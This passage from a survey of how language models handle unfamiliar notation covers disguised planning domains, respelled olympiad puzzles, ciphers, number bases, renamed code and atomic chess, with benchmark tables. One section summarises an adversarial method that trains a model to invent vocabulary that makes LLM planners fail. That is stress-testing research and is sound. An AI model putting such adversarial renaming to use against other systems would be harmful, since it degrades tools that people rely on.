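| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 161 | 142 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 233 | 203 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 245 | 231 | 3.9 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 2023 | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the strongest classical planner when the names were ordinary and almost as many when they were random. By contrast, GPT-4 succeeded only once in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted each problem only once, so its small remaining gap of 14 problems is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems with random names than with ordinary ones, probably by luck.

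GPT-4.1 has one of the smallest gaps in the table, but with the names replaced it failed every problem it had previously solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller gap than GPT-5, though GPT-5 solved more problems in both versions. Progress in planning is therefore only loosely related to progress in coping with new names.

Replacing the names hurt DeepSeek-R1 much more in some domains than in others. The number of problems it solved fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld and from 10 to none in Sokoban, but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts at a gate. Language models did especially well in domains with repetitive plans, such as Spanner, and finding such plans may depend less on the names.

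The random names also made Gemini 3.1 Pro use far more reasoning tokens, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536. The scores don't reflect this increase, and the gap between them might have been wider with a lower token limit.

### The choice of new names matters

Renaming only some of a problem's facts can affect a model's performance. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave unfamiliar names to a gradually increasing share of Blocksworld's facts. A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no facts renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model never refused a problem, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose requirements weren't met, even though the possible moves and the shortest plans were the same.

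The choice of replacement words also affects performance. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on 35 games defined by written rules, asking them to work out a game's state several steps ahead. Replacing the terms lowered scores only mildly on average. Scores fell most with ordinary dictionary words, less with numbered placeholders such as term1, and least with random strings.

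This suggests that misleading names add a difficulty beyond the loss of helpful ones. A model that reads "harmony" has to use the meaning given in the rules and ignore the ordinary one. Results on Mystery Blocksworld may therefore overestimate how much trouble an unfamiliar notation alone would cause.

In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), however, ChatGPT reasoned better about relationships between people when the relations had plain labels such as r1 than when they had random names like ckxovsaq. The paper attributes this to tokenization, which often splits such a string into single letters. The games study could have found the opposite because of better models, a different task or both.

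Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the most damaging names. They trained a small language model to propose new names for the terms in a planning problem, rewarding it mainly when another model's plan failed. A conventional solver then confirmed that each renamed problem was still solvable. The table gives single-attempt success rates for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, on Blocksworld and on Unlock, in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door.

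| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Deceptive names, untrained model | Names from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |

The names from the trained model show how badly a reasoning model can fail, but a typical unfamiliar vocabulary would hurt performance less. It is also hard to guess which names will be difficult. For example, o4-mini did better with names that a language model had chosen to be deceptive than with English words picked at random.

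Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each disguised name meant, using a third task in which an agent walks to an object. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies with which it had failed to plan. When they rewrote the problems using its answers, it planned well. So DeepSeek-R1 could decode the names and plan, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Results were similar for o4-mini and for Blocksworld, although the models had somewhat more trouble recovering the meanings.

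### Respelling a language puzzle

In language puzzles, unlike planning problems, the solver has to discover the rules. A linguistics olympiad gives school students some sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and asks them to translate others. In principle, they can do this without any knowledge of the language. A language model may already know something about it, so Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the spelling in *LingOly-TOO* to try to make that knowledge useless.

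Khouja and colleagues took 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad and made up to six respelled versions of each. In every version, they swapped the letters of the unfamiliar language consistently, treating combinations that stand for one sound, such as sh in English, as single letters. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed details about its speakers that a solver doesn't need.

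Exchanging letters at random, as in a simple cipher, could make the puzzle unsolvable. One problem uses the Turkish ending that means "without", which is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair are formed in similar ways. Speakers make both o and u, for example, with rounded lips and the tongue towards the back of the mouth. Khouja and colleagues therefore exchange these vowels only as whole pairs.

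Here is a small puzzle based on that rule. The respelled version swaps e with o and i with u. Each consonant in the sequence v, z, k, d, l, s, t becomes the next one, and t becomes v.

| Meaning | Turkish noun | "Without" it | Respelled noun | "Without" it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | ev | evsiz | oz | oztuk |
| tongue | dil | dilsiz | lus | lustuk |
| arm | kol | kolsuz | des | destik |
| salt | tuz | tuzsuz | vik | viktik |

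A solver sees only the meanings and the respelled words. The respelled word for "meat" is ov, and the question is how to say "without meat". Comparing the columns shows that the ending is -tuk after oz and lus but -tik after des and vik. The ending depends on the noun's last vowel, with -tuk after o or u and -tik after e or i. Since ov contains an o, the answer is ovtuk.

Solving the Turkish version takes the same comparison and gives etsiz, which becomes ovtuk in the new spelling. Anyone who knows Turkish can write etsiz without looking at the examples, but knowing Turkish doesn't help with ovtuk.

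If i and u had been swapped but e and o left unchanged, -tuk would follow e and u, and -tik would follow o and i. A solver could still learn those groups from the four examples. But the groups would no longer match how the vowels sound, so a solver who had seen only three of the vowels would have little basis for predicting which suffix follows the fourth.

Different puzzles need different restrictions on which letters can be swapped, so Khouja and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules for each problem. In Somali, for example, one ending changes from -tay to -day after the throat consonants q, c and x, so these three can only replace one another, and t and d have to stay fixed.

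Two team members with olympiad experience checked the preparation of every problem. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad then examined a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning steps solved them. Respelling may still make a puzzle slightly harder in itself, since people's scores also fell, by 5.7 percentage points in a trial with 172 participants.

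### Scores before and after respelling

The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. On the respelled ones, the highest score was GPT-5's 48%, according to the March 2026 revision of the *LingOly-TOO* paper. An answer counts only if it matches the correct answer exactly, so ovtik would score zero in the miniature puzzle.

Reasoning helped considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 44% on the respelled puzzles with reasoning and 30% without it. Inconsistency across respellings was a bigger problem. GPT-5's score fell to 29% when only the worst respelling of each question was counted. That figure partly reflects chance, because the worst of six attempts will be lower than the average even if the spellings are equally hard. Some respellings made a puzzle easier for the models.

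One possible cause is that the new letter sequences produce unhelpful tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23, an open multilingual model from 2024, by splitting the text into single characters. This didn't raise its scores on either the original or the rewritten questions. But Aya 23 solved fewer than 9% of even the original questions, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models. The model may also have been unfamiliar with text split this way.

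The loss is easier to trace to the models' knowledge of the languages. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. For instance, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without the examples. The models' average loss was large for some widely spoken languages, reaching 59 points for a Japanese puzzle and 57 for an Italian one. Among the harder puzzles, losses were generally larger for languages with more speakers.

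A model could do better on the original puzzles because it knows the language or because it has memorized the published answers. To separate these explanations, Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25% on the originals and 15% on the respelled versions, while GPT-4o scored 16% and 9%. Memorized answers can't explain these drops, since the models couldn't have seen the puzzles. But with only five problems, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

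### Helpful words and recalled solutions

Whether a model should be able to manage without meaningful words depends on what those words contribute. In a planning problem, the prompt contains all the rules, so a solver doesn't strictly need meaningful names, but they can save work. Someone who reads "pick up" knows without checking the rules that the hand is no longer empty. Using this information is legitimate as long as the names are accurate, and people usually choose names to convey it. If the name "Blocksworld" instead prompts a model to reproduce a plan it has seen, success is much weaker evidence of its ability to plan.

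Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems, so the models probably did not recall complete plans, but they may have recalled strategies. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known method of moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks. In its reasoning on the disguised problems, it consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile (in which robots paint a floor) from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four domains.

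Disguising the names reduced the number of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by seven both in the four domains it still recognized (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). If ordinary names helped mainly by identifying the domain, the loss should have been smaller in the domains the model recognized anyway. The equal losses fit better with the idea that names help the model keep track of the rules, though the numbers are small and the domains differ in difficulty. Obadinma and Zhu's translation experiment can't separate these explanations, because restoring meaningful names brings back both the hints they give and any cue to recall a solution.

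Solvers of language puzzles are supposed to infer the rules from the examples without using outside knowledge. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested whether models use such knowledge by deleting one example from each of 53 British olympiad puzzles. In 46 of them, they could delete the only example containing a word that at least one question needed. One puzzle in Pali, an ancient Indian language, lost its only example of *hoti*, meaning "is". Three leading models were told to say so if they lacked the information to answer, but they rarely did and often gave the correct answer anyway.

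Some of those answers could still come from reasoning. Majmudar and Filatova's method compares whole words, so a solver might reconstruct a missing word from a related form elsewhere in the puzzle. Deleting examples from respelled puzzles would help to distinguish reasoning from memory, because a model couldn't remember the new spelling of a word like "is".

But strong models don't always need outside knowledge. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the problems from the individual contest of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad while they were still secret. The languages included Iquito and Komnzo, which have little written material for a model to learn from. Members of the olympiad's jury graded the answers and explanations without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 received 79.5 points, above the gold-medal threshold of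 70 and enough for fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash received 60.5, at silver-medal level.

Sánchez and colleagues found that the strongest models may have known something about some of the languages, but that this didn't significantly help them. The best models of late 2026 could therefore probably score higher than GPT-5's 48% on the respelled puzzles. The comparison with the olympiad is rough, because its problems kept their original spelling and the jury gave credit for explanations.

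Even *LingOly-TOO* allows some use of prior knowledge. In a puzzle on Taa, a language of southern Africa, many students got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* was borrowed from English and meant "box". Khouja and colleagues left such words unchanged wherever respelling them would have made the puzzle harder. A model can therefore use its knowledge of English to recognize *bòkòsè*, even though the benchmark is meant to prevent it from using its knowledge of Turkish to write *etsiz*.

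## Numbers, ciphers, mathematics and code in unfamiliar symbols

### Shift ciphers

Solving a cipher means restoring the original spelling, which the respelled language puzzles never require. A shift cipher, one of the simplest kinds, moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, going back to a after z. The reader decodes it by moving every letter back by the same number. Here is the word "rook" under two shifts.

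| Plain text | r | o | o | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | e | b | b | x |
| Shift of 12 | d | a | a | w |

Shifting each letter of "rook" forward 13 places gives ebbx, and shifting each forward 12 gives daaw. A reader decodes both the same way, counting back 13 letters from e or 12 from d, and passing from a to z, to reach r. Changing the shift is an unusually clean re-encoding because it moves each letter of ebbx back one place to give daaw and leaves the correct answer, "rook", unchanged.

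But people use some shifts far more than others. Internet forum users hide spoilers and puzzle answers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. Introductions to ciphers often use a shift of 1, because it is the simplest, or a shift of 3, because Julius Caesar used it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) searched a large collection of web text and found a shift of 13 over 100 times as often as a shift of 12.

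They then asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news website at each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2 and fewer than 3% with any of the others. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other.

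Difficulty can't explain these scores. If counting further made decoding harder, the score for a shift of 2 would fall between those for 1 and 3, and the score for 13 would be lower than for any smaller shift. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses shift ciphers because the number of steps depends on the size of the shift, while the shift's popularity depends on history and convention. Tokenization, which can hide a word's letters from the model, is also an unlikely cause. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, it spelled 99.9% of them correctly.

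GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent English. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." With a shift of 10, it decoded another sentence as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The second example comes from a later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models. One of them, Claude 3, also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had a more general method, but it still did noticeably better with a shift of 13.

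### How often the task, the answer and the input occur

A model's accuracy in decoding a shift cipher depends on the sentence as well as the shift. In a 2023 study, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on rot-13 versions of ordinary sentences ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), grammatical but odd ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and the odd ones with their words scrambled. Its accuracy was 51% on the ordinary sentences and 13% on the scrambled ones, although decoding works letter by letter and shouldn't depend on whether the result makes sense.

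McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, a basic result about probability. A language model has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. For a cipher, it should be zero for every answer except the correct one, which would make the second factor, how common the answer is as text, irrelevant. But if a model has only a rough grasp of the cipher, several answers seem to fit, and the second factor helps decide between them.

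In one test sentence, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded the verb as "changed". The two words differ by one letter in rot-13 (punagrq and punatrq). To illustrate with invented figures, if "changed" is 50 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence, a model whose reading of the cipher favors "chanted" by 19 to 1 will still choose "changed", by 50 to 19. A more reliable reading that favors "chanted" by 1,000 to 1 will lead the model to choose it by 20 to 1.

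This suggests more generally that a model's accuracy depends on how often the task, the answer and the input occur in its training text. A model learns the procedure for a rare task less well, so it relies more on what text usually looks like, which works only when the answer is ordinary. The frequency of the input matters least, because models can often apply a procedure to inputs they haven't seen. Even so, GPT-4's accuracy at encoding sentences into rot-13 was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. The exposure account of chess is a special case, in which PGN is the common task and other formats are rare ones.

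Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. For numbers, web text mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82%. Reversing the order therefore lowered accuracy only where the reversed order was rare.

GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin, a children's code that turns "main" into "ainmay". It translated 13% correctly into an invented version that differs only in its ending, -uv instead of -ay, so "main" becomes "ainmuv".

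The account doesn't predict every score. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents, since shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. A model may also learn more from such a text than from a forum post that only uses a cipher.

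### Ciphers after GPT-4

Reasoning greatly reduced the effect of rare shifts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview decoded likely sentences about equally well with the rare shift of 12 and the common shift of 13. With less likely sentences, it still did better with 13. Its accuracy on the cipher also still depended heavily on the answer's probability, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

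The rare shift also took o1-preview far more reasoning tokens, even when accuracy was the same. The model also needed many more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, which is a rule change, although it scored 99.9% on this rare version and 100% on the common one. Accuracy near 100% can therefore fail to reflect a difference in how much reasoning the model needs.

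Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested both English words and nonsense words to separate the effect of familiar words from that of familiar shifts. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave exactly the right text in December 2024. Each figure is based on 25 texts, so one text accounts for 4 percentage points.

| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
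| Decoding, English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding, nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding, English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding, nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Caesar's shift of 3 helped GPT-4o only with English words. Musawi and Lu conclude that the model had probably memorized how common words look in that cipher. Decoding and encoding results differed because GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions before answering when it decoded, but gave only the final text when it encoded.

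GPT-4o often gave wrong answers even when it stated the rule correctly. When Musawi and Lu asked it to include a table of letter substitutions with its answer, the substitutions were right, and when they asked it to include a Python function, the function always worked. DeepSeek-R1 had similar trouble with disguised planning problems, where it could work out what the names meant but often failed to plan with them.

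The preference for ordinary text was sometimes explicit in the output of reasoning models. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, repeatedly treated its decoded nonsense words as possible errors because they weren't English, and ran out of tokens without answering. DeepSeek-R1 did something similar in February 2025 but eventually decoded the one example that Musawi and Lu tried. It failed all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. In four of them, the only mistake was swapping neighboring letters, such as writing "hz" instead of "zh".

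All these models are from early 2025 or before, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make far fewer mistakes. Judging by o1-preview's results, any remaining mistakes would most likely be in unusual text with rare shifts.

### Adding in base 9

Ordinary numbers use base 10, which has ten digits and columns for ones, tens and hundreds, from right to left. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and its columns are for ones, nines and eighty-ones. Here is 57 + 68 in both bases.

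| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 7 and 8 (fifteen) | One ten and 5 left over: write 5, carry 1 | One nine and 6 left over: write 6, carry 1 |
| Add 5, 6 and the carried 1 (twelve) | One ten and 2 left over: write 12 | One nine and 3 left over: write 13 |
| Answer | 125 | 136 |

Whether base-9 addition is a re-encoding depends on which questions the tester pairs. The two sums in the table use the same digits for different quantities, so keeping the digits and changing how they add up is a rule change. But 57 and 68 in base 9 are the numbers people normally write as 52 and 62, and their sum, 114, is 136 in base 9. If the tester pairs 52 + 62 in base 10 with 57 + 68 in base 9, only the notation changes.

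This re-encoding demands more than the disguised planning problems did, because a solver can't translate a number by looking up each digit in a list. To convert 57 from base 9 to base 10, the solver has to multiply 5 by 9 and add 7, which gives 52. Otherwise, it has to learn to work in base 9 and carry at nine instead of ten.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 1,000 additions of two-digit numbers in each of five bases. To check that it understood the base, they also asked it which number comes after a given one.

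| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

When GPT-4 answered directly, its accuracy was 77 percentage points lower in base 9 than in base 10. It could usually count in base 9, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of the gap. Other models did worse, with Claude 1.3 falling from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9.

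The differences among the unfamiliar bases fit the frequency account well. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarely used. Extra symbols can't have been the main problem, because base 16 needs six letters as extra digits and base 11 needs only one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bases may not be equally hard. For example, sums in base 9 are slightly more likely to need an extra digit. This can't account for a gap of 77 points, especially as the same effect would make base 8 even harder.

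Accuracy fell in every base as sums got longer, but it fell much less in base 10. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, since a model that has memorized answers has less need to work through each column.

### Other bases and newer models

By 2024, short problems in bases other than ten no longer reliably caused language models to fail. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in its test of number bases. The test accompanied a set of olympiad puzzles about languages such as Ndom, which uses base six, and Yoruba, which uses base twenty. So if a model struggles with such puzzles, the base alone is probably not the reason.

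Isolated mistakes persisted on longer sums. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) shows DeepSeek-V3 adding 411 and 421200 in base 5 and getting 422211 instead of 422111. Adding in base 10 would have given 421611. The model carried correctly but wrote 2 instead of 1 in the third column from the right, where 4 + 2 is 11 in base 5.

A model can add numbers in an unfamiliar base by carrying in that base, or by converting them to base 10 and converting the answer back. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows responses that use each method for 66 + 50 in base 7. One converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146. Conversion lets a model use base-10 arithmetic, which it does best, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

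Smaller models still fail on more demanding tests. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models from 2025, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. The models added and multiplied numbers of up to ten digits in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. The base 7 prompts explained when to carry.

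Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of the base 7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. This difference doesn't measure the effect of notation alone, because multiplication is harder than addition in any base. Attempts at base 7 multiplication also averaged 7,391 tokens against a limit of 10,240, so some may have failed because they ran out of tokens.

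The repeated attempts show that many of the failures weren't consistent. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt but solved 98% of them at least once, so it must have been able to produce the correct procedure. But it never succeeded at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

### Renamed variables and turned coordinates

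Algebra offers a simpler re-encoding, because the letters that stand for quantities are arbitrary. For example, the radius *r* that gives a closed cylinder of surface area *S* the greatest volume is *r* = √(*S*/6π). If the radius is written *k* and the surface area *w*, the answer becomes *k* = √(*w*/6π), and the reasoning is the same. A problem that uses *h* for the radius and *r* for the height is equally valid, but a solver who uses the usual formula for the volume, π*r*²*h*, will get it wrong.

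*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) consistently renames the variables and parameters in problems from the Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. It leaves constants such as π alone, and the equations and solution steps stay the same.

A separate set of variants changes the problem itself but keeps the general plan of the solution. In the cylinder example, removing the lid would change the answer to √(*S*/3π) but not the steps. These variants put new content in the old notation, so a lower score could come from the new calculations. The renamed problems are no harder mathematically, so a lower score on them must have another cause. The model may confuse the new names, or it may no longer recognize a problem whose published solution it remembers.

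Wu and colleagues tested another change that leaves the underlying mathematics the same. They used compass directions to describe where objects were and asked for the objects' coordinates. Normally, east is (1, 0) and north is (0, 1). In one version they rotated the axes by 180 degrees, which makes east (−1, 0) and north (0, −1), so the correct coordinates only change sign. Working step by step, GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 98% of the normal problems but only 9% of the rotated ones, even though it stated the new directions correctly every time they asked.

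GPT-4 did much better, at 71%, when only north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues note that some programming libraries draw graphs with the vertical axis upside down, so this version may have been more familiar. Google's PaLM-2 was less accurate than GPT-4 on the normal problems, at 84%, but scored 91% when the axes were rotated by 180 degrees, so a model that is better at the usual version of a task isn't always better at an unusual one.

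### Exchanged names in Python

Something similar happened with computer code. In Python, `len` gives the length of a list and `print` displays a value. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so a programmer who then wants the length of a list must write `print`. If the rest of the program swaps the names too, it does exactly what it did before. This is a re-encoding because Python's rules allow it, but both names are now misleading.

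Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested language models on such swaps in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023). The models did not account for the swap, and larger models did worse. The frequency account can explain this unusual result. A larger model is generally better at predicting how code continues, and code almost always uses `len` with its normal meaning. That advantage hurts the model on this task if it gives the normal meaning more weight than the one line that changes it.

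The result covers models from 2023 or earlier and doesn't show that more capable models always perform worse when names are changed. On disguised planning problems, the most capable models of 2025 and 2026 did far better than GPT-4. Those models reason before answering, which gives them a chance to identify and apply an unusual definition. Their test also used random names with no competing meaning.

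### When a programming language's rules change

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so position 4 in "qrstu" is u. Wu and colleagues invented a version called ThonPy that numbers them from 1, which makes position 4 the letter t. They asked GPT-4 to work out what programs in each language do and to write programs in each for a given task.

| Task for GPT-4 | Kind of change | Python | ThonPy |
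|---|---|---|---|
| Give a program's output, directly | Rule change | 58.4% | 18.6% |
| Give a program's output, step by step | Rule change | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Write a program, all 164 tasks | Re-encoding | 87.4% | 68.2% |
| Write a program, 53 tasks where the numbering matters | Re-encoding | 82.5% | 40.5% |

Changing the language from Python to ThonPy counts as a rule change when GPT-4 has to give a program's output, because the same program may then have a different correct output. It counts as a re-encoding when GPT-4 has to write a program, because the desired behavior stays the same and only the code differs. For program writing, the last row is more informative, because an ordinary Python solution also works in ThonPy for many of the 164 tasks.

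GPT-4 couldn't solve the problem just by subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets, because Python also uses brackets to look up entries in a dictionary, where a number is a label and not a position. ThonPy requires a solver to follow what the symbols do, as the base 9 sums do and renamed variables do not.

Later tests redefine the symbols more directly. If a test defines + as subtraction but leaves the line x = 7 + 2 unchanged, x becomes 5 instead of 9, so this is a rule change. To make it a re-encoding, the tester would also have to define − as addition and rewrite the line as x = 7 − 2, so that x is still 9.

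PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark from October 2025, gives models the formal rules of a small programming language and then alters them. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) reports that the best of 11 models predicted up to 90% of final results correctly under the standard rules. Scores fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with altered rules and more complex programs. Complexity alone can make a program harder to follow, so the altered rules didn't cause every loss.

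Some of the benchmark's tasks also require a complete record of a program's steps, and even the best models scored only 35% on these. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) argues that such demanding tasks leave it unclear where models' ability ends. It instead asks models whether a program runs successfully or breaks one of the supplied rules, and which rule it breaks. In one version, familiar operators have new meanings, such as + for subtraction. Asking only for the outcome makes it easier to tell a model that can't apply the new rule from one that makes a mistake somewhere in a long record.

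### Writing in esoteric languages

Programmers have also invented languages as jokes or puzzles, and these provide unfamiliar notations that nobody designed to test language models. Brainfuck has just eight commands, each a single character. Where a Python programmer would write a + b, a Brainfuck program that adds two small numbers looks like this:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The commas read the two numbers into neighboring memory cells. The part in square brackets repeatedly takes 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches 0. The program then moves back to the first cell and outputs the sum.

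*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on 80 programming problems in Brainfuck and four other esoteric languages. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has at least 340 times as much Python as code in any of these languages, and over 60,000 times as much as in the rarest. Models solved all 80 problems in mainstream languages, but the best score in an esoteric language was 11.2%. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved scores by only 0.8 percentage points.

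The problems and the required program behavior stay the same, so this is a re-encoding, though an extreme one. The gap of 89 percentage points reflects more than unfamiliarity, because even people who know Brainfuck well find it much harder to write than Python. They have to build even addition out of single steps and keep track of which memory cell is in use. The scores date from March 2026, and models have since become considerably better at programming, so the current gap may be smaller.

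The kinds of error help to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the least rare of the five languages, models mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In the rarer Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most of the failed programs weren't valid. A model that writes valid Brainfuck has learned the notation, so its remaining errors may come largely from how hard the language is to use. With the rarest languages, the models often hadn't learned the notation well enough to attempt the problem.

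## Telling notation apart from other causes of failure

Models do badly in Brainfuck partly because they have seen little of it and partly because it is hard to use. Many changes of notation also change the difficulty of the task, the length of the answer or how software grades it. To find out how much the notation itself matters, a tester has to vary it and these other factors one at a time.

### New rules in the old notation

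Atomic chess uses the ordinary board, pieces and notation, but every capture sets off an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and everything on the neighboring squares except pawns. A player whose king explodes loses. After 1. Nf3 a6 2. Ng5 a5, White can play 3. Nxf7 in either game. In standard chess this gives up a knight for a pawn, because Black's king can take the knight, but in atomic chess it wins at once, because the explosion on f7 reaches the king on e8.

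In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (2026), Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions, half from standard games and half from atomic ones, under both standard and atomic chess rules. On average, the models' moves reduced their winning chances by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules. The positions and the notation were the same under both, so neither can explain the difference.

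The size of the difference is partly due to the choice of positions. Co and Konuganti used only positions where the best standard move is a severe blunder in atomic chess, which maximizes the penalty for falling back on standard chess. Without this filter, the effect was hidden. Mistakes may also do more damage in atomic chess, where one capture can end the game, so even a player who knew both games equally well might lose more under atomic rules.

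The models did use the new rules to some extent. Their play collapsed when the prompt left out the rules, and more reasoning reduced the losses without eliminating the gap. A companion paper, Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, describes a recurring mistake in which a model correctly worked out that a move was bad under atomic rules and then played it anyway. GPT-4o similarly stated the right cipher substitutions and then failed to apply them. A tester who sees a model state a convention correctly and then ignore it therefore can't tell from this alone whether new rules or new symbols caused the failure.

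In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess and asked models whether short openings were legal. The swap makes 1. Nf3 illegal, because a knight that starts on f1 can reach only e3 or g3. GPT-4 judged ordinary openings well, but after the swap it did about as well as guessing. Every move was still in standard algebraic notation, so this failure was not a notation gap, although it resembles one.

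A tester could turn this into a notation test by leaving the pieces where they are and swapping their letters, so that B means knight and N means bishop. White's usual knight move is then written 1. Bf3, which is legal. If the pieces had swapped places instead, 1. Bf3 would be illegal, because the bishop on g1 would be blocked by its own pawns. The two tests give the model almost identical text, and comparing the scores would show whether it handles new names or a new starting position better. As with base-9 arithmetic, the kind of change depends on which answer the tester counts as correct.

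### Unfamiliar positions in a familiar notation

Unfamiliar content can also lower a score when the notation and the rules both stay the same. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three sets of 500 positions, all given as FEN strings:

- Common positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
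- Random-move positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side, and none of them was in the database.
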